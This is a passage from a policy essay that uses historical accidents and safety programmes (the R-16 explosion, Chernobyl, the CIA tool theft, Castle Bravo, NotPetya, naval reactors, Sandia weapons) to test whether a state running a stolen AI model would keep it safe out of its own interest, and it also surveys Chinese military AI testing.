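These cases support the self-interest argument where a fault is visible and threatens the operator's own people or budget. Even then, officials do not always test honestly. The American soldiers who would ride in the Bradley armoured vehicle had the most at stake in tests of whether it could survive enemy fire, but they did not design those tests, and the army's early ones were unrealistic. Congress responded in 1986 by requiring tests with live ammunition, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

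Tests can also miss dangers to an army's own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The army had used the Patriot for years, and its operators had strong reason to avoid killing people on their own side.

### What China's military says and publishes

Chinese military writers know that AI can endanger its user. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on the subject. The writers complained of scarce battlefield data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. They also worried that commanders could not trust systems whose decisions nobody could explain. An earlier CSET study by Ryan Fedasiuk, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military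 Capabilities* (2020), found concern that military AI could fuel an arms race and lead states to misread each other's intentions.

This is decent evidence that people inside the Chinese system understand the operator's stake, but weaker evidence that the military is careful in practice. A researcher who writes that the military needs better testing implies that its current testing falls short, and may be seeking funding to improve it. Journal articles also do not show whether the officers who choose weapons agree.

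China's government has made similar statements. In 2021 it told a UN meeting on weapons that states should keep weapon systems under human control and improve their ability to assess the safety of military AI. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both leaders would lose a great deal from a mistaken nuclear launch, so the agreement fits the view that self-interest works best at preventing catastrophes. The agreement included no way to check what either side does.

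China has no public counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon and after which tests. Its best-known public standard for testing language models, from 2024, applies to chatbots that companies offer to the public. It specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and many of the risks it lists concern forbidden or illegal content. The standard shows how an operator's own stake shapes its tests. The government has detailed tests for the failures it fears most, but a model could pass them all and still attack the wrong network.

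In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the military's Academy of Military Science, had built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT performed about 90% as well as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the military was using it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this.

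In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, one of the companies that American agencies accused in September 2026 of distilling American models. If the accusation is right, parts of China's military may already use AI that learned some of its behaviour from American models, though this would not involve stolen weights. Tenders show what the military wants to buy, but they seldom describe how it tests what it receives.

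### How far public records reach into classified work

Public rules show what a state is willing to promise, and changes to them show what direction its leaders favour, but both are poor evidence of what happens in a classified programme. Hegseth's January memorandum has a classified annex, and Trump's June order called for another. Either annex could require stricter tests than the public text or allow weaker ones.

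In its audit of the American test office, GAO found that the office had lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder for staff to oversee programmes that involve classified information. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes. So even in a country with an independent tester and a legislature that audits it, secret weapons may receive less checking than public ones. A secret programme might make up for this with better testers or more time, but no public document shows that any has.

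The known cancellations are a biased sample too. The public learned about the Sergeant York and the colliding boats because Congress paid for the weapons openly or because someone talked to a reporter. Classified programmes may have secretly dropped unreliable AI for equally good reasons, in which case the public record makes armed forces look less careful than they are, but the same secrecy would also hide accidents.

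## Secret state programmes that harmed their operators or foreigners

Older secret programmes are easier to study than current ones because governments have opened some of their files. Five programmes that went wrong are relevant to the four counterpoints to the self-interest argument. They are all known failures, so they can show how an operator with a stake in safety may still be careless, but not how often this happens.

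### The marshal who sat beside his rocket

In October 1960 the Soviet Union was preparing the first test of the R-16, a missile meant to carry nuclear warheads as far as the United States. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the strategic missile forces, was in charge. He and the missile's chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, hoped to present the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with a successful launch before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November.

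Crews fuelled the rocket on 23 October. The safety rules required all non-essential personnel to leave the area, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel, according to *Nedelin's disaster*, RussianSpaceWeb's reconstruction from witnesses and documents. The rocket was leaking more than two drops of fuel a second, which the managers called acceptable.

Then a badly designed control panel burst the wrong set of seals, letting corrosive propellant flow towards the engines. After that the rocket could stand fuelled for two days at most. The head of the test range later said that his team had proposed draining it but did not get permission. Technicians repaired the rocket with the fuel still inside. Nobody had written a procedure for draining it, and a drained rocket could not have been used for another launch attempt.

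On 24 October, when the launch slipped another half hour, Nedelin went to the pad to find out why and sat down within 20 metres of the rocket. He had received at least two calls from the Kremlin that day. Crews were rushing through several jobs at once, and someone had left a switch in the wrong position after a test. When the crew reset it, the second-stage engine started and burned through the fuel tank below. About 250 people were around the rocket. The official count was 92 dead, including Nedelin, and other counts are higher.

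Nedelin's own life depended on avoiding an accident, but where he chose to sit suggests that he did not believe the rocket would explode. In the accident model, he is an operator who bears all the harm but greatly underestimates the risk.

Nedelin and Yangel seem to have largely set the deadline themselves. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) cites the memoirs of Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket designer, who wrote that work on the R-16 was ahead of schedule. The Soviet weekly Ogonyok instead blamed the race to catch up with the Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*. Both may be true, but even a state in an arms race could have waited a few weeks. The explosion delayed the programme by about three months, since the next R-16 did not fly until February 1961.

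Insiders could see the danger. Two senior engineers hoped to persuade Yangel to postpone the launch, and all three men survived because they were on a cigarette break together when the rocket exploded. The officers responsible for safety at the pad were Nedelin's subordinates and could not make him leave. An internal reviewer who had the power to clear the pad, and whose career did not depend on Nedelin, might have saved most of the victims. The reviewer would probably not have prevented the explosion, because earlier tests had failed to reveal the flaw in the control system.

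The government's investigators blamed that flaw and the managers' overconfidence, but punished nobody. Leonid Brezhnev, who led them, reportedly said that the guilty had already been punished. The investigators recommended better safety measures and repairing the damaged pad within 10 to 15 days. According to RussianSpaceWeb, they also wanted tests to resume in November. On the same date three years later, a fire in a missile silo at the same range killed at least seven people, and in 1980 a rocket exploded during fuelling at another Soviet site and killed 48. The military had still not solved the problem of having too many people near fuelled rockets.

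### The reactor fault that the designers knew about

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet type used to generate electricity. Operators slow a reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the nuclear reaction going. In an RBMK, each rod had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. As a rod came down from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency stop could speed up the reaction there for the first few seconds.

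Soviet specialists found this effect by experiment in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl unit that later exploded. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's advisers revised their first account of the disaster, includes a Soviet commission's history of what happened next. The project's scientific manager warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. The specialists proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting the number of rods operators could withdraw completely.

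The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants of the fault and said that he would correct the design, but he did not. The limit on withdrawing rods never came into force either. The designers therefore did not keep the fault entirely from the plants, but everybody seems to have forgotten the warning. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The designer's version of the limit might not have prevented the accident, because it would have let operators fully withdraw 150 of the 211 rods. The Soviet commission calculated that this could leave the equivalent of only three to five rods in the reactor, when the operating rules required at least 15.

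Other knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. An RBMK near Leningrad had an accident in 1975 that pointed to similar weaknesses, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it. They knew that the rule about 15 rods helped them spread power evenly through the reactor, but not that the rods also kept the reactor from becoming unstable when its cooling water boiled. The equipment that calculated the number of rods was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

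On the night of the accident, the staff were testing a turbine at low power, with almost all the control rods withdrawn. When they inserted the rods, the power surged. The IAEA advisers think the rods probably made a decisive difference, although they are not certain what started the surge. They still blame the staff for serious misjudgements, above all for changing the test plan on the spot.

The Soviet state had a large stake in avoiding this accident. It lost a reactor, had to evacuate about 116,000 people that year and spent huge sums on the clean-up. But the designers who could have fixed the rods had different incentives. A redesign would have meant admitting that more than a dozen working reactors were unsafe, and they would have got no credit for preventing an accident. A court later sentenced the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years each, but none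 of the reactor's designers stood trial.

The advisers concluded that an independent review would surely have revealed the design faults. Some evidence supports this. When Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they left out the rods but provided data about the reactor. Foreign analysts could not reproduce the explosion from these data alone, so they looked for a further cause and seem to have been the first to suggest the effect of the rods publicly. However, they already knew that an explosion had happened, which reviewers before the accident would not have known.

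However, Soviet specialists had found the fault more than two years before the accident. The main difficulty was that they needed someone who could shut the reactors down until the designer replaced the rods, and the Soviet nuclear regulator was neither independent nor strong enough to do that. An independent regulator with that power could have worked in complete secrecy, so this case is evidence for a powerful internal reviewer as much as for external scrutiny.

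After the disaster, engineers developed an emergency system that inserted its rods in 2.5 seconds instead of 18, added permanent absorbers and switched to a different fuel. The speed of these repairs suggests that the state could have made at least some of them earlier.

If several ministries ran copies of a stolen AI model, their engineers could make the same mistake. One team might find a fault, send the others a memo and promise a correction, but each ministry would assume somebody else was fixing it.

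### A theft the CIA did not notice

In spring 2016 an employee of the CIA stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) acknowledged that if the thief had passed them to a hostile state and nobody had published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the CIA might likewise be unaware of the theft of most of the data on the systems it used for its operations.

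The team could not determine how much the employee had taken. Its estimate ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes.

Few organisations have a stronger interest in protecting secrets than the CIA, and the tools were among its most sensitive. But the unit that made them had prioritised building new ones over security. Its programmers shared administrators' passwords, no effective controls stopped them from copying files to portable drives, and the network did not record their activity well enough to reveal a theft. The unit had also failed to prepare for its tools becoming public.

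The CIA knew about the weakness, although it did not notice the theft. After breaches at other government agencies, it understood that it needed better safeguards, and it had installed them on its main office network. It was slower to extend them to the networks used for operations, partly because of what the team called cultural resistance. The programmers' network had passed its security certification and met all the agency's requirements at the time. No single officer had the power to make sure every system was secure, so nobody was accountable.

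Congress also relied on the CIA's self-interest when it exempted intelligence agencies from the cybersecurity requirements that apply to the rest of the federal government. According to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, lawmakers reasonably expected agencies with such valuable secrets to do more than the rules required. Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, now considers the exemption a mistake.

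Outside rules may or may not have prevented the theft from the CIA. The Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' personnel files, was subject to those rules, and its inspector general had published warnings about its security for years. Yet in 2015 it admitted that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. Monitoring rules might at least have helped the CIA notice its loss sooner.

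The task force's report is also good evidence that a secret agency can examine itself frankly. The task force wrote it for internal use and blamed the agency's leadership and culture as well as the thief, Joshua Schulte, a former employee who was sentenced to 40 years in prison in 2024. However, the task force started work only after outsiders had announced the theft. The CIA blacked out most of the recommendations in the public version, so outsiders cannot check how many it has followed.

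A state that runs a stolen AI model could have it stolen in turn. An employee might copy the weights and sell them, and the buyer would know even less about the model's faults than the state did. If the buyer also kept quiet, the state might never learn of the other copy.

### Fallout on the Marshall Islands

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It governed the islands under a United Nations trusteeship, but they were not part of the United States. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands more than 100 miles away. The military evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of its own men, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), a history written for an American defence agency, puts the number of islanders who received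 excessive doses at about 665, including people the military did not evacuate.

The planners made cautious assumptions in their forecast. They allowed for 12 hours of dangerous fallout, although experience suggested six. They included smaller particles than earlier studies had considered necessary, which doubled the area they treated as dangerous, and they assumed that the wind would spread the dust more widely than usual. From this they predicted that the inhabited islands would be safe.

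Their forecast depended heavily on one earlier hydrogen bomb test, in 1952. That test left very little fallout on the surrounding islands, and scientists could account for only about 5% of the debris. According to a popular theory, the rest was trapped in the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above the weather, where it would scatter and become less radioactive before it fell.

The commanders did not fully trust this theory. They kept the rule that high winds had to blow away from the inhabited islands, even though their weather officer wanted to relax it. But they still assumed that dangerous dust would fall from a column about 15 miles wide. It fell from a cloud about 100 miles wide, and much of it was coarse grains that came down within hours. The explosion also yielded 15 megatons instead of the planned 6, although Kunkle and Ristvet attribute the forecast error mainly to the cloud.

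Better forecasting was in the military's interest, since the fallout also hit its ships and the weather station where the 28 men worked. The planners' mistake therefore looks more like ignorance than indifference. They might have looked harder for the missing 95% of the debris from 1952. After Bravo, scientists quickly worked out how to measure fallout by sampling seawater and used the method on another bomb in the same series.

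But evacuation would have protected the islanders even if the forecast was wrong. In 1946 the US Navy moved the people of Rongelap, one of the atolls that Bravo later contaminated, before testing much smaller bombs at Bikini. In 1954 it left them at home, partly because the 1952 test had seemed so harmless. Moving a few hundred people for several weeks would have cost very little compared with the test. This part of the case best fits the externality counterpoint, because the planners saved money and trouble by leaving other people at risk.

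Secrecy made the harm worse. The public knew there would be tests in the Pacific that year, but not when. The crew of the Fukuryu Maru, a Japanese fishing boat, had no warning and were 14 miles outside the official danger area when the fallout reached them. The National Security Archive notes that the danger area existed to keep out spies and had nothing to do with health. All 23 of the crew became ill, and one died that September. For security reasons, American specialists would not tell the men's doctors what the fallout contained.

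Outside scientists could have asked about the missing debris if they had seen the secret data from 1952, and the islanders could have asked to leave if anyone had told them about the test. The United States could have released the data and told the islanders without publishing the design of the bomb.

After the Bravo test, the military enlarged the danger area tenfold, to 570,000 square miles, and exploded five more bombs in the series by the middle of May. The Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. American officials conceded that their requests were "eminently reasonable" but said that the tests served peace and security. The heads of the armed forces also rejected a pause because they thought the Soviet Union would use it to catch up. Protests over Bravo helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, so outside pressure did change American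 practice, but it took nine years.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, sent users of a Ukrainian accounting program an update with destructive software hidden in it. The software, known as NotPetya, scrambled a computer's contents and displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It spread between computers on its own, using passwords it found along the way and a tool that an unknown group had stolen from the US National Security Agency.

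The White House called the NotPetya attack "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Andy Greenberg, writing in Wired in 2018, cites an American government estimate of $10 billion in total damage. Much of it fell on companies far from Ukraine.

| Company | Country | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | United States | $870 million |
| FedEx, mainly its subsidiary TNT Express | United States and Netherlands | $400 million |
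| Saint-Gobain | France | $384 million |
| Maersk | Denmark | $300 million |
| Mondelez | United States | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | United Kingdom | $129 million |
| Rosneft, Evraz and Home Credit Bank | Russia | No reliable figures |

Security firms disagreed about how badly NotPetya hit each country, probably because they could see only their own customers' computers. ESET, a Slovak firm, found about 80% of infections in Ukraine and 9% in Germany. Kaspersky, which is Russian, listed Russia and Ukraine as the two countries most affected.

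The damage outside Ukraine may not have been an accident. Some researchers think the GRU underestimated how far its software would spread through the networks of international companies, while others think it meant to punish anyone who did business in Ukraine. The infections in Russia support the first view, since the GRU presumably did not want to attack Russia's largest oil company.

Russia's own losses were small compared with the total damage. Even a tenth of that total would have meant $1 billion in losses for Russian companies, more than Merck lost. That seems unlikely, because Rosneft said it had switched to a backup system and kept producing oil. The GRU did not bear these losses itself, so they were an externality even within the Russian state.

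An internal reviewer could have protected Russian companies fairly easily. Criminal groups in Russia often design their malware to skip computers with a Russian keyboard setting, and the GRU could have done something similar. But that would not have helped the victims abroad. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost the use of some of its heart, X-ray and surgery systems for about a week, according to a 2020 American indictment. A reviewer who served only Russia's interests would have had no reason to worry about such victims.

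The United States imposed sanctions on the GRU and several of its officers in March 2018, partly because of NotPetya, but it had already sanctioned the GRU in 2016. In October 2020 it charged six GRU officers, who are unlikely to stand trial while they stay in Russia. The European Union also imposed sanctions that year. Russia denied responsibility and paid no compensation. Some victims turned to their insurers, and Merck spent years in court before settling its $1.4 billion claim.

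Russia's behaviour afterwards gives mixed evidence. When it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe, which also cut the remote connection to 5,800 German wind turbines. Yet Microsoft reported that year that Russia had been careful to keep its file-destroying software inside Ukrainian networks. Russia may have learned from NotPetya, or it may have feared drawing NATO into the war. Either explanation would support the self-interest argument, because nobody outside Russia had inspected the software.

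### How much of the harm came back

These cases, together with the crash of a Soviet satellite in Canada, give a rough idea of how much a state pays when it harms foreigners and they find out who did it.

| Harm | Size of the loss or claim | What the state paid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese losses from Bravo and other tests | $4.2 million, the largest claim Japan is known to have considered | $2 million in 1955 | 48% |
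| Marshall Islands, all American tests | $2.4 billion in tribunal awards | $150 million fund from 1986 | 6% |
| Soviet satellite debris in Canada, 1978 | C$6 million claimed | C$3 million in 1981 | 50% |
| Chernobyl fallout outside the Soviet Union | No agreed total | Nothing | 0% |
| NotPetya outside Russia | Most of $10 billion | Nothing | 0% |

The shares are rough because a claim can be larger or smaller than the real harm. Canada, for example, claimed less than half of what it spent on the search and clean-up. The two victims that recovered about half of what they claimed or considered claiming were governments with some influence over the state that had harmed them, and the sums were small. Japan was a Cold War ally, and the American ambassador in Tokyo wanted a quick settlement to avoid bad publicity. Japan received its $2 million within a year, while the Marshall Islanders whom Bravo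 had harmed got nothing until the mid-1960s.

Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, the United States paid $150 million and Marshall Islanders had to drop all pending lawsuits, which had sought $7.1 billion according to Inkstick's *Forgotten Fallout*. A special tribunal then awarded more than $91 million for injuries and $2.3 billion for property damage, but its money had run out by 2009 (Briscoe, 2025).

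The people of Enewetak, another test site, received $1.6 million of a $385 million award, or 0.4%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Supreme Court*. In 2007 the tribunal awarded Rongelap more than $1 billion (Johnson, 2007, *Pacific Nuclear Victims Awarded One Billion Dollars*, AFP), but it had almost nothing left to pay with.

By its own count, the American government has provided more than $600 million to the affected communities, including money for health care and resettlement. That would raise its share to about a quarter of the tribunal's awards. By 2024 it had paid more than $2.6 billion to people harmed at home by its nuclear programme, such as uranium miners and residents downwind of the Nevada test site. This group was much larger, so the totals do not prove that the government valued Americans more, but the Americans did have members of Congress to press their case.

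Payments made decades later also do little to encourage care. At 5% interest, a government that expected in 1954 to pay $150 million in 1986 could have covered it by setting aside about $31 million. The officials who approved the Bravo test could expect to have retired by 1986.

A state that harms foreigners can suffer diplomatic and political damage as well as having to pay compensation. Bravo damaged American relations with Japan and strengthened the campaign against nuclear tests, which may have mattered more to American leaders than any payment. Sanctions and expulsions of diplomats also hurt the state responsible, although it is hard to separate the effect of NotPetya from that of everything else Russia did. A defender of the self-interest argument can reasonably count such damage as part of the operator's stake, as long as someone identifies the operator.

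Low compensation also occurs outside secret state programmes. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, a well-known American company that India could sue. India claimed $3.3 billion, and in 1989 the company settled for $470 million, or 14% of the claim. Union Carbide paid something because it could be identified, but the victims still bore most of the loss.

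### Similar accidents in the open

Five failures don't show how often secret programmes fail. A historian could find five to write about whether secret programmes had twice as many accidents as open ones or half as many. A secret programme that ran safely for thirty years and then closed may have left little record beyond a budget line. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, and Kunkle and Ristvet describe Bravo as the only one that caused immediate harm to civilian populations, though some of the others caused illness later.

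The cases may also make insiders' warnings look more reliable than they are. Before four of the five accidents, someone inside had noticed part of the problem. Engineers wanted to postpone the R-16 launch, Soviet specialists had found the fault in the control rods, and the CIA knew that its networks needed better monitoring. A scientist had reported possible fallout from the top of the 1952 cloud, which the planners of Bravo regarded as mainly of academic interest. But investigators look for such warnings after an accident and usually find one. If staff also raise similar worries before most successful tests, a director who ignores one may be acting reasonably.

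Open programmes have had similar accidents. In 1965 a fire in an American Titan II missile silo in Arkansas killed 53 workers who were upgrading the silo with the fuelled missile still inside. The public knew about the silo, and newspapers reported the accident at once. Another Titan II exploded in Arkansas in 1980 and killed an airman, so publicity had not made the missiles safe. Ordinary companies also overlook intruders. Hackers broke into the guest database of Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott later bought, and went unnoticed for four years, until 2018.

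The closest comparison to Chernobyl is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned that the same mistake could uncover the fuel at another plant, but the company did not pass the warning on. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, the operators made the same mistake and about half of the fuel melted. A regulator, journalists and courts were all watching American reactors, but the operators at Three Mile Island still had not received the warning.

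Outside scrutiny seems to have mattered more after the accident. A presidential commission traced how the warning had been lost and published its findings, and within a year the industry had set up an institute so that plants could share reports of faults. The IAEA advisers' report says that the Soviet Union, which could read all of this, had not acted on the lessons by 1986.

Containment is another explanation for the difference in harm. American licensing rules required a strong containment building, and the one at Three Mile Island kept in most of the radioactive material. The RBMK reactor at Chernobyl had only partial containment, which could withstand about two of the more than 1,600 fuel channels failing at once. Many more burst in the accident.

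## Secret state programmes with good safety records

Some secretive state programmes have run dangerous technology for decades without a disaster. The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme is the strongest historical case for relying on an operator's own stake in avoiding accidents. Its reactor designs are classified, and the civilian nuclear regulator has no authority over the reactors.

Hyman Rickover, then a navy captain, founded the programme in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. Its first submarine, Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. The programme has now operated 273 reactors for a total of more than 7,700 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), according to *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, a notice from DVIDS, the American military's news service. The Navy reports no reactor accident in that time.

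### How good the Navy's record is

A clean record over 7,700 naval reactor-years is less conclusive than it sounds. Civilian power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide and had three major meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 30% chance of running for 7,700 reactor-years without a major meltdown. Naval reactors are also much smaller than civilian ones.

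Radiation doses are better evidence because the Navy measures them for every exposed worker every year. Mueller, Caskey and Tyson (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities*, report that nobody in the programme has received a radiation dose above 2 rem in a year since 1979. In 1967 the programme adopted a yearly limit of 5 rem, which was stricter than the government required until a federal limit of 5 rem took effect in 1994. These are the programme's own figures, but GAO (1991), Congress's auditor, checked the records of the programme's laboratories and land-based training reactors and found them accurate. Doses there were lower than at commercial nuclear plants.

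The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, with 228 men aboard in total. Investigators thought that a burst pipe on Thresher had probably caused the reactor to shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to climb. The shutdown protected the reactor but may have led to the crew's deaths, and the Navy later introduced a faster way to restart the reactor.

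A nuclear submarine's crew lives for months in the same hull as the reactor, so they have a stake in its safety. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) lists the crew's closeness to the reactor among its reasons for stricter standards than civilian plants need.

The Soviet navy was at least as secretive as the American one, and its submariners had the same stake in avoiding accidents. Yet in 1961 the reactor on K-19 lost its coolant, and eight men died of radiation sickness within weeks. Nine died after an accident on K-27 in 1968, and a reactor explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok killed ten in 1985. The difference between the two navies' safety records must lie largely in how the two countries designed and managed their reactors.

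### Rickover's system

When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order to preserve the way he had run the programme. The order requires the director to have a technical background in naval reactors and sets an eight-year term (Reagan Library, 1982). The same person runs the programme's branches in the Navy and the Department of Energy and can go directly to either secretary. The two secretaries can end the term early only if they agree. Congress later wrote the order into law, and in December 2025 it again provided that the order stays in force until a law changes it.

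A director who serves eight years is more likely to still be in the job when a fault surfaces. However, the director is in charge of designing the reactors as well as setting and enforcing their safety rules, so safety is not separate from engineering, though both are separate from the admirals who want their ships at sea.

Staff have to report very small faults. By July 1990 the nine land-based training reactors had produced more than 12,000 incident reports in 247 reactor-years, nearly one a week per reactor. GAO's auditors read over 1,700 of them and found blown fuses, loose wires and a worker who had forgotten to wear a radiation meter. According to Mueller and colleagues, the programme has repeatedly widened its definition of an incident to cover smaller faults as its performance improved. A manager therefore cannot look good by having fewer incidents than a predecessor.

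The technicians who monitor radiation must also stop anyone who works unsafely. Such rules do not always work. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle, that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that this "did not reflect reality". The Navy backs up its rule with inspections. In the three years to December 1990, the programme's field offices carried out 919 formal audits of its laboratories and training sites, about six a week.

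Even under this system, sailors who taught at the Navy's reactor training site in Charleston cheated on their qualification exams for about seven years without being caught. The Navy found out when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it, and it disclosed the cheating in 2014.

### How much outsiders saw

The naval reactor programme is exempt from review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator, but has often asked for such reviews. Its early training reactors went before either the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the regulator's expert advisers, or the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed later designs and changes to them.

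These reviews had some effect. The commission objected that one training reactor might release too much radiation in an accident, and the programme modified the reactor. Another reactor, in Idaho, did not strictly meet the rules on distance from the public, but the commission accepted it because almost nobody lived nearby.

The programme also learned from faults at civilian plants. Between January 1988 and August 1990, one of its laboratories reviewed 360 of the commission's notices about faulty or unreliable parts and found that 30 applied to the programme's reactors.

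A congressman who had heard allegations of unsafe conditions asked GAO, an outside body, to review the programme. GAO's staff spent 14 months on the review, had full access to classified information and invited more than 4,000 laboratory workers to contact them outside office hours. They found no basis for the allegations, but they did find that in 1986 sailors removing asbestos at a site in New York had worked for three months in air that broke federal limits. The programme was very careful about radiation but had been much less careful about asbestos, a more ordinary danger. Its own investigators had blamed poor planning and control of the work.

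The programme had also been less careful with its waste. Until 1978, one of the laboratories and its main training site buried acids, solvents and other chemicals in landfills. Many companies did the same at the time, but the externality argument would predict this practice, since a leaking landfill mainly endangered the neighbours.

Congress may have mattered most by protecting Rickover. The Navy twice passed him over for promotion to admiral, which would have forced him to retire in 1953. Senators objected, and the Navy promoted him. Without people outside the Navy who knew of his work and could overrule his superiors, the programme would have lost its director before its first submarine sailed.

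Foreign governments also have some influence. American nuclear warships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and territories, and those governments could refuse them entry after an accident. They can do this because the ships' existence is public, even though the Navy keeps their designs secret. The Navy therefore has a reason to protect foreigners that an operator hiding its AI model would not have.

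The Navy itself did most of the daily work of keeping these reactors safe. But civilian experts reviewed the designs from the early years, so we can't tell from the programme's history what the Navy's own stake in avoiding accidents would have achieved alone. Outside review still depends largely on the programme's consent. When the government cut back the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 2025, it kept reviews of naval reactors within the committee's remit "when requested", according to the committee's *Summary Report* (2025).

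### Sixteen years of warnings about nuclear bombs

No American nuclear weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion, though one came close. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One of them went through most of its arming steps.

Parker Jones was a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. In a 1969 memo, he concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit as the plane broke up could plausibly have defeated the switch. The public did not see the memo until 2013.

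In 1968 the Pentagon decided that a weapon in a crash or fire should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of exploding with nuclear force. Sandia's engineers tested parts of older weapons and could not show that the weapons met this standard. For instance, a fire could char a circuit board so that electricity flowed where it should not.

They designed a solution with two parts. A "strong link" blocks the electricity needed to set off the weapon unless the link receives a particular pattern of signals, which an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a component that the weapon needs to explode, built to fail in a fire before the strong link does.

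In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of Sandia, told the officials responsible for the weapons in a letter that some older ones should be refitted or retired. Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013) describes how Robert Peurifoy, another senior engineer there, spent years pressing for this while the armed forces preferred to spend the money on new weapons. New weapons had the safer design from 1977, but by the start of 1990 only about half the arsenal had it.

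The government acted faster once Congress and the press took an interest. In May 1990 the Washington Post reported the laboratories' concerns about a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert, and in June the Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered it off those aircraft. The House Armed Services Committee also asked three physicists with security clearances, Sidney Drell (who led the panel), John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the safety of the whole arsenal. Their unclassified report, published in December, recommended Sandia's safety system for every weapon.

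The Drell panel also warned about the Trident II submarine missile, whose warheads surround a rocket motor with propellant that can detonate, but the Navy kept the design.

Sandia's engineers discovered the danger and invented the remedy without outside help, which is good evidence that insiders can find serious faults. Their case was also unusually clear, because the bombs at Goldsboro had fallen on the United States. Yet 16 years passed between Fowler's letter and the Drell report. Despite its huge stake in safety, the operator changed new weapons on its engineers' advice but did not pay to change all the old ones.

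### Why Congress stopped trusting the weapons plants

The plants that made the material for these weapons had a much worse record. The Atomic Energy Commission ran them and judged whether they were safe. When Congress split up the commission in 1974, it gave civilian reactors an independent regulator but left the safety of the weapons plants to the agency that ran them. The Department of Energy soon took over the plants.

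In 1984 people living near a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, learned that uranium had got into local wells. The Department of Energy had known for about three years. After the Chernobyl disaster, the department asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine its reactors for making plutonium and tritium. The academy's 1987 report found that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, partly because its own staff had less expertise than they did. The report recommended independent oversight.

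Congress agreed, and in September 1988 it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's five members have access to classified information and can publish recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy has to answer in public. They cannot fine a plant or order it to close.

Within days of the law, congressional investigators released a contractor's memo listing 30 serious incidents over three decades at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, most of which the public had not known about. The department had already shut the reactors down that summer, and in February 1991 it was still only planning to restart two of them, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991).

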